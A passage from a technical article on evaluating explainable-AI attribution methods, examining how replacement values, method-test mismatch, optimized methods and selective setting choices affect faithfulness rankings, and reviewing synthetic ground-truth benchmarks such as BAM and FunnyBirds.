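How much a matching replacement matters depends on the gaps between methods. When the test filled in removed features from surrounding pixels, the matched Shapley values scored 0.47 and the worst mismatched version scored 0.40, still ahead of LRP at 0.35. Blücher and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement does not dominate the test. That is true of first place here, but the 0.07 advantage from matching is larger than LRP's 0.05 lead over saliency averaged over noisy copies, and much larger than the 0.02 gap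 between plain saliency and integrated gradients. A match could easily change the order of methods that close together.

Using the same replacement as the test doesn't guarantee that a method will win. In this test, PredDiff, which hides one patch at a time, scored 0.33, and ArchAttribute, which adds one patch to a fully replaced image, scored 0.25. Both used the test's replacement, but LRP beat them without replacing anything.

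Mismatched Shapley values did not lead in every test. In the deletion test with diffusion fills, which none of the methods had used, LRP scored 0.21, Shapley values based on training patches scored 0.22, and those based on the mean scored 0.20. These differences are small for a sample of 100 images.

A paper can also introduce a method together with a test that suits it. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) modified both RISE and the deletion score. On a ResNet50, the modified RISE beat the original by 14% on the ordinary deletion score and by 25% on the modified one. The absolute improvements were closer, at 0.057 and 0.064. The percentages differ more because scores were lower on the modified test. On VGG16, the absolute improvements were 0.026 and 0.041, so the modified test favoured the modified method more clearly there.

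### Three methods that agree with each other and the test

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to recognize a mismatch. The study compared methods on relational databases, which store records in linked tables, and scored columns by their importance across a whole dataset rather than for one prediction. It used eight prediction tasks, such as predicting whether a clinical trial would succeed, and two main neural networks.

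Three of the four methods hide a column by replacing its values with a fixed one: the mean for numbers, the mean internal representation for text, the median for dates, and the most frequent value for categories. One of these methods hides a single column at a time, and the other two estimate Shapley values. The test uses the same replacements and measures the average absolute change in the prediction, first after hiding the top columns and then after keeping only those columns.

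The fourth method, mask learning, uses different replacements. It learns a number between 0 and 1 for each column and blends the column's values with those of a randomly chosen row in that proportion. Training adjusts these numbers to preserve the predictions while keeping as few columns as possible.

The three methods with fixed values often agreed closely in their rankings and test scores, while mask learning frequently diverged. Any of four differences could lower mask learning's scores, so this pattern does not show that it is less faithful, and Levi-Yosefi and colleagues don't say that it is. Its replacements differ from the test's. Its goal also differs, because it looks for a set of columns that suffice together. It blends values inside the network instead of changing the table. Finally, it often gives many columns the maximum score of 1, and the test then hides those columns in alphabetical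 order.

Different rankings did not always lead to different scores. In one task, the rankings from mask learning and Kernel SHAP had a similarity of only 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test scores were close.

The agreement among the other three also comes partly from the test's design. When the test hides only one column, it computes the same quantity as the single-column method, so no other method can score better on the same data. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues recommend the single-column method as a substitute for Shapley values because it typically ran about nine times faster than Kernel SHAP. Their results support this for users who accept the fixed values, but not for other replacements.

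Two further runs could show whether mask learning scored lower because of the mismatch or because its attributions are unfaithful. One would train mask learning with the fixed values, and the other would repeat the test with values from random rows. If mask learning caught up in both, the mismatch would be the likely cause.

### Training a method on the test score

A developer can go further than matching the replacement and train an attribution method to get a good score. Møller and colleagues did this in October 2026 with a method called Ra-NEM. A second network learns to produce heatmaps for the classifier, which stays unchanged. At each training step, the procedure picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ pixels with the highest scores and replaces the rest. The loss is

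$$-f\big(\tilde{x}(T_k)\big),$$

so training rewards heatmaps whose top pixels preserve the original prediction. Averaged over all values of $k$, this output is the insertion score. Møller and colleagues knew of no earlier method that optimized these curves directly, but *Learn to Rank* had trained on a differentiable form of both scores in April.

Ra-NEM's score was its insertion score minus its deletion score, with blur as the replacement for insertion and zero for deletion. Ra-NEM was also trained with both replacements, along with noise. It had the highest average over four classifiers, 0.494, and ranked first on three of them. On VGG16 it ranked fifth, with 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE. Training on the score doesn't guarantee the highest score, because Ra-NEM's heatmap network has to generalize to new images, while RISE runs the classifier on altered copies of each new image.

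Ra-NEM may have won because it was trained with the same replacements used in the test. Møller and colleagues compared it with RISE and integrated gradients on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, using each replacement separately. The methods ranked in the same order every time, although Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrank from 0.20 with zero to 0.06 with blur. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since Ra-NEM had seen all three replacements in training.

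In a more informative experiment, a version of Ra-NEM trained only with noise scored 0.465 in the standard test, which uses zero and blur. The version trained with all three replacements scored almost the same, 0.468, and the best competing method on ConvNeXt scored 0.44. Using the same replacements in training and testing therefore explains little of Ra-NEM's success on this network.

When a ranking is optimized for the hiding test, a high score shows that the optimization worked. It isn't evidence that the test measures faithfulness, because the test defined the goal. An optimized ranking is still useful for showing how good a score can get. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) suggests that every hiding test include two reference orders, one random and one found by a brute-force search for the best score.

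### Choosing the settings after seeing the results

Even if no method matches the test, a tester can influence the ranking by choosing among acceptable settings, with or without bad intent. If three methods are equally good and a tester tries three settings whose results are independent, each method has a $1 - (2/3)^3 = 0.70$ probability of ranking first at least once.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched for favourable settings on purpose. They compared LRP, saliency and Kernel SHAP on four image collections: handwritten digits, items of clothing, chest X-rays and ImageNet photographs. They varied three choices that look innocent:

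- the number of pixels replaced at each step (three options)
- the replacement (normal noise, uniform noise or blur)
- whether to normalize the attribution scores.

These make 18 settings for each collection. Wickstrøm and colleagues took one common setting as the standard and then, for each method, looked for the setting that most favoured it over the other two.

On handwritten digits, changing only the replacement changed which method won. With uniform noise, saliency ranked first, Kernel SHAP second and LRP third. With blur, the order was LRP, saliency and Kernel SHAP. On chest X-rays, the search could make any of the three methods win, as the table shows (lower scores are better).

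| Settings | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

The top-ranked method was harder to change on the other collections. Across all four collections, three of eight attempts to promote a method that did not already lead under the standard settings put it in first place. On clothing and ImageNet, saliency kept the lead whichever method the search favoured, though on ImageNet its lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3.79 to 0.45.

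Wickstrøm and colleagues also searched separately for the settings that gave each method its best score. This lowered LRP's score on handwritten digits from 25.20 to 7.86. Such drops are poor evidence of manipulation because the scores seem to be sums over the steps of the test rather than averages, so replacing more pixels per step lowers them for every method. A changed ranking is more meaningful because all methods then share the same settings.

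### Averaging the ranks

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the methods under every setting and averages the ranks. For $M$ methods and a set $A$ of settings, method $m$ gets

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \frac{\text{rank}_m(a)}{M},$$

where the best method under a setting has rank 0 and the worst has rank $M - 1$. A tester can no longer win by reporting a single favourable setting.

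Averaged over all four collections, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41 (lower is better). The standard deviations were 0.14, 0.31 and 0.30, so the differences between methods were no larger than the variation between settings. The remedy makes manipulation harder, but here it left no clear winner.

The average ranks also fit poorly with the individual results. On clothing and ImageNet, saliency ranked first under the standard settings and in all three searches, yet it has the worst average rank on both. The searches may have missed settings in which another method leads, since they looked for a large gap in scores rather than for first place. The ranks may also be wrong, because some of the reported standard deviations can't be right. LRP has an average rank of 0.26 on ImageNet with a standard deviation of 0.00, but with three methods each setting can only contribute 0, 0.33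 or 0.67, so the ranks must vary to average 0.26.

As with averaged scores, the result still depends on which settings the tester includes, as Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge. Two of their three replacements are forms of noise, so noise counts twice as much as blur. Like Meta-Rank's pooling of test cases, averaging can't remove a bias that all the settings share.

### What a paper should report

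In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attribution methods. It covers the method's reference values, the meaning of a missing feature, the random seeds and at least one measure of faithfulness. No item requires authors to name the replacement used in the test or to say whether it matches the one used in the method.

One of the checklist's own examples reports an insertion score of 0.74 for integrated gradients with a blurred image as the reference, but doesn't say what filled the hidden pixels. The reader therefore can't tell whether the test also started from a blurred image, which would match the method's reference. Sarpong and Commey do warn elsewhere that both scores depend on the replacement, and they offer the checklist as a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

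A few additions would let readers detect both problems:

- *The replacement in each method and in the test, side by side.* The description should include details such as the strength of a blur or the number of random draws.
- *Scores with a matched and a mismatched replacement, for every method that hides features itself.* The difference shows how much of a lead comes from the match. Blücher and colleagues' cross-table and the noise-only version of Ra-NEM are examples.
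- *A separate ranking for each replacement, with a random order included.*
- *Every setting the authors tried, and which ones they fixed before seeing the results.* This makes selective reporting visible, as long as the list is complete.

Readers can't check that last condition from the paper alone. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest an open database of standardized benchmark results, where anyone could compare a published ranking with the rankings under other settings.

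## Can anything outside the test show which ranking is right?

Even if every replacement produces the same ranking, that ranking could be wrong, because the replacements could share a flaw. For example, they might all give compact heatmaps an unfair advantage, because a network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours. To check accuracy, researchers need cases where they already know something about the right answer.

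### Dogs in a bamboo forest

For *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has 100,000 images that combine ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene. They trained one ResNet50 to name the object and another to name the scene. A faithful attribution method should give a pasted dog higher scores for the first network than for the second.

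Removing the pasted object confirmed that the object network relied on it and the scene network did not. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance level, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. This check needs no invented pixels, because the original photograph shows what was behind the object. The evaluation itself compares heatmaps and never hides the pixels that a method rates highest.

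Yang and Kim used three scores:

- *Model contrast* is how much higher a method scores the object for the object network than for the scene network. Grad-CAM did best among the heatmap methods.
- *Input dependence* is how often a method gives the pasted object a lower score than the piece of scene it covers, when explaining the scene network. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best.
- *Input independence* uses a dog-like pattern that barely changes the network's outputs. Adding it should change the region's score by less than 10%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best again, while most other methods gave the pattern much higher scores in over 80% of images.

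The plain gradient did well on the last two scores but poorly on model contrast, so the ranking still depended on the score even when what mattered to the network was known.

The third score also favours the plain gradient for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. In a linear model with weights 1 and −1, adding 5 to both features of the input $(1, 1)$ leaves the output at 0. The gradient doesn't change, but gradient times input goes from 1 and −1 to 6 and −6, which still correctly sum to 0. Because Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, they would count the first feature's rise from 1 to 6 as an error.

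They ran no hiding test on these networks, so their results can be compared only loosely with hiding tests on other networks. ROAR also ranked the plain gradient ahead of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, although all three did worse than random in that test. Samek and colleagues' hiding test ranked saliency last, but among a different set of methods.

### Birds with removable parts

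*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To remove a beak, the tester renders the scene again without it, so the image shows whatever was behind it.

Birds with missing parts are not unfamiliar to the networks, because Hesse and colleagues removed random parts from half of the training images. If several species had all the remaining parts, the training target gave each of them equal probability. A network that learned this perfectly would output

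$$f(x_S) = \frac{1}{\text{number of species that have all the parts in } S}$$

for each matching species. If all species are equally common, this is the probability of the species given the visible parts. FunnyBirds can therefore provide the conditional answer without a generative model.

It also has the weakness of the conditional answer, seen earlier with a feature and its unused copy. The parts allow 2,592 combinations, but only 50 are used. If those 50 were chosen at random, about two-thirds of the species could be identified from any four of their five parts. For these birds, a perfect network would still give the correct species a probability of 1 if the tester removed any one part.

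Hesse and colleagues track the raw output instead, which can still fall. But the design of the birds doesn't determine which part should cause the largest fall, so the researchers measure each part's effect by removing one part at a time. Their "ground truth" therefore also comes from a hiding test, though one with unusually good replacements. They acknowledge that it assumes a simplified model that treats each part separately.

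The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's part scores and the measured drops, calculated from the published results.

| Network | Grad-CAM | RISE | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | **0.50** | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.10 | 0.12 | **0.18** | 0.08 |
| Vision transformer | 0.40 | **0.58** | 0.30 | 0.02 |

A different method ranks first on each network. The lead on the transformer is clearer than the lead on the ResNet-50, which is weak evidence because integrated gradients' correlation changed by 0.06 when Hesse and colleagues used a larger set of test images.

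Of two other FunnyBirds tests, one removes all the parts that a method marks as important and the other keeps only those parts. Both check whether the predicted species changes. On each network, the two tests rank the four methods in the same order. On the transformer, they put integrated gradients first, RISE second and Grad-CAM third, while the single-part test puts integrated gradients third. All three tests use the same network, images and way of removing parts, so the disagreement comes from what each test measures.

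The results agree only partly with hiding tests on photographs. Gradient times input came last on all three networks, as it did on Blücher and colleagues' symmetric relevance gain, but it had come first in Meta-Rank. Hesse and colleagues also found that taking absolute values slightly lowered the overall score of integrated gradients, contrary to earlier pixel-level results. The drop comes mostly from a test of whether explanations for different species highlight different parts, which ordinary hiding tests don't measure.

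Researchers still use FunnyBirds. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses its standard procedure and three supplied networks. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) measures how well attributions predict the effect of two other kinds of change to the image, and notes that this tests something different from the original part removal. In that paper, two variants of integrated gradients rank in opposite orders on FunnyBirds and an ImageNet test.

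### What the labels require and what the model uses

Newer datasets plant features in other settings. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books and treats the shape's area as the correct heatmap. This avoids replacing features but assumes that the network uses the whole shape. A network could tell a square from a circle by one corner, and a heatmap highlighting only that corner would then reflect the network accurately but match the shape poorly.

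Tabular data has the same problem. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) describes a dataset of 1,000 rows in which the label comes from a weighted sum of features, and the weights serve as the correct explanation. The weights correctly explain the label, but if some of the features were correlated, a trained model could predict the label almost as well with different weights.

BAM's accuracy checks reduce this uncertainty by showing how much a network depends on the planted object. In one experiment, Yang and Kim pasted dogs into all the bamboo forests and varied how many other scene types also contained dogs. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when only bamboo forests had dogs, but made almost no difference when at least seven of the ten scene types had them. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog fell as the network depended less on it, while guided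 backpropagation kept outlining the dog. The checks show only that the dog matters more to one network than to another, not how important each pixel is.

It is also uncertain whether results on planted features apply to natural images. Yang and Kim offer no guarantee, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one, though this isn't always true. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE may miss important bird parts because the parts are small, which would matter less for a large object in a photograph. *FunnyNodules* (2025), a dataset of artificial lung nodules, comes with a warning that its results do not transfer directly to real medical data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) provides more natural-looking pairs of images, such as a street scene with and without a car.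 These pairs are meant for a different kind of interpretability tool, but similar ones could make the images in part-removal tests more like real photographs.

Testing on a simpler model avoids the uncertainty about which features the model uses. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) used a decision tree, whose rules anyone can read, and scored its correct explanations with existing faithfulness metrics. Even the best metric was 30% away from the value it should have given, and the paper concluded that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

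The replacement values could cause some of that error. Suppose a tree checks whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5, and the pixel's value is 0.1. Replacing it with black leaves the tree on the same branch, so a correct explanation gets no credit for naming that pixel.

### Disturbing the input and the model

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test metrics without knowing the correct explanation. Their framework, MetaQuantus, disturbs the input or the model's weights, computes new heatmaps and applies the metric again. Minor disturbances, such as noise of at most 0.001 per pixel, leave the predicted class unchanged, while disruptive ones are strong enough to change it.

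A sound metric should give similar scores and keep the attribution methods in the same order after a minor disturbance. After a disruptive one, its scores should be clearly different and worse. MetaQuantus rates how well the metric meets each of these four requirements, from 0 to 1, and averages the ratings.

A metric that always returns the same scores gets full marks for the first two requirements and none for the others, an average of 0.5. On ImageNet, the ordinary hiding test averaged 0.70. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the summed attribution scores of random sets of pixels with the drop in the model's output when they are replaced, averaged only 0.48. After a minor disturbance, it kept methods at the same rank about a third of the time, as chance would with three methods. Both metrics filled hidden pixels with random values, which may have contributed to the instability.

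Hedström and colleagues also compared replacements, but only for faithfulness correlation. They tested black, random values and the mean, each with four sizes of pixel set. The mean with sets of 102 pixels scored best, but the 12 settings differed little. They did not test a conditional fill.

A clear winner would not have shown which ranking is right either. In the linear model with weights $(1, 2, 3)$, tiny changes to the input don't alter the ranking, whether features are replaced with zero or with the mean. Both rankings are reliable, yet gradient times input comes first with zero and last with the mean. Hedström and colleagues warn that a metric can be reliable without being valid.

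The requirement that scores get worse after a disruption is also debatable. A model with scrambled weights still has a correct explanation. If the model is linear, gradient times input changes along with the weights and still gives the best order for replacing features with zero. A metric that kept rating gradient times input highly would be right, but MetaQuantus would give that metric a lower score.

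### When two criteria prefer opposite explanations

Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, so a tester has many ways to get conflicting answers. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, gave a precise definition of such conflicts. Two criteria $F$ and $F'$ are *rank-non-equivalent* if there is at least one model output with two explanations $e$ and $e'$ such that

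$$e \succ_F e' \quad \text{and} \quad e' \succ_{F'} e,$$

where $\succ_F$ means "is more faithful according to $F$". A tie under either criterion does not count.

The proof that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations differently (are "rank-non-equivalent") uses a model with four features and an output of 20. Replacing the features with zero one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's two highest-rated features.

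| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each criterion ranks a different explanation first, even though the replacement value is always zero. The first explanation exactly predicts the four drops in output from removing single features. The second identifies the pair of features that best preserves the output on its own, and the third identifies the pair whose removal lowers the output most.

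Shanklin and colleagues describe each criterion by the altered inputs it uses, the response it counts as good and the way it combines the results. They rewrite eight existing criteria in this form and argue that these share a general idea of faithfulness but test different claims about the model. Two such criteria can rank two methods in opposite orders without either criterion being wrong. But if two procedures are meant to measure the same quantity and rank the methods in opposite orders, at least one procedure is wrong.

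The framework does not exclude bad criteria on its own. Comprehensiveness with its sign reversed meets all the formal conditions, although it would rank the explanation whose features matter least highest. The tester still has to justify the claim being tested.

### Do different replacements ask different questions?

Shanklin and colleagues leave open which kind of disagreement a replacement causes, because it depends on the setting and the method. But under their definition, deletion scores that use zero masking, marginal resampling and conditional resampling are all rank-non-equivalent to one another, because any two of them put some pair of methods in opposite orders in the linear model with weights $(1, 2, 3)$.

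These reversals are not necessarily errors, because each type of replacement measures the effect of a different change to the input. An attribution method can be right about the effect of setting a feature to zero but wrong about the effect of replacing it with a typical or a plausible value.

A reversal is a real conflict if the tester intended both replacements to represent the same thing. If black and the mean colour are both meant to represent "no information" but produce opposite rankings of two methods, at least one of them doesn't represent it. Similarly, if two generative models are meant to estimate the same conditional distribution but still produce different rankings after many draws, at least one has estimated it badly.

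The purpose of an explanation sometimes narrows the choice of replacement values. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, from researchers at Wells Fargo, that computes Shapley values by replacing an applicant's details with those of an approved reference profile. They argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the applicant was rejected rather than approved. One example in the official guidance also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score.

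Even in this case, the purpose of the explanation doesn't fully determine which ranking is right. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. For a photograph of a dog, the tester usually doesn't even have an approval threshold to help choose between black, the mean colour and a generated patch as the replacement for removed pixels.
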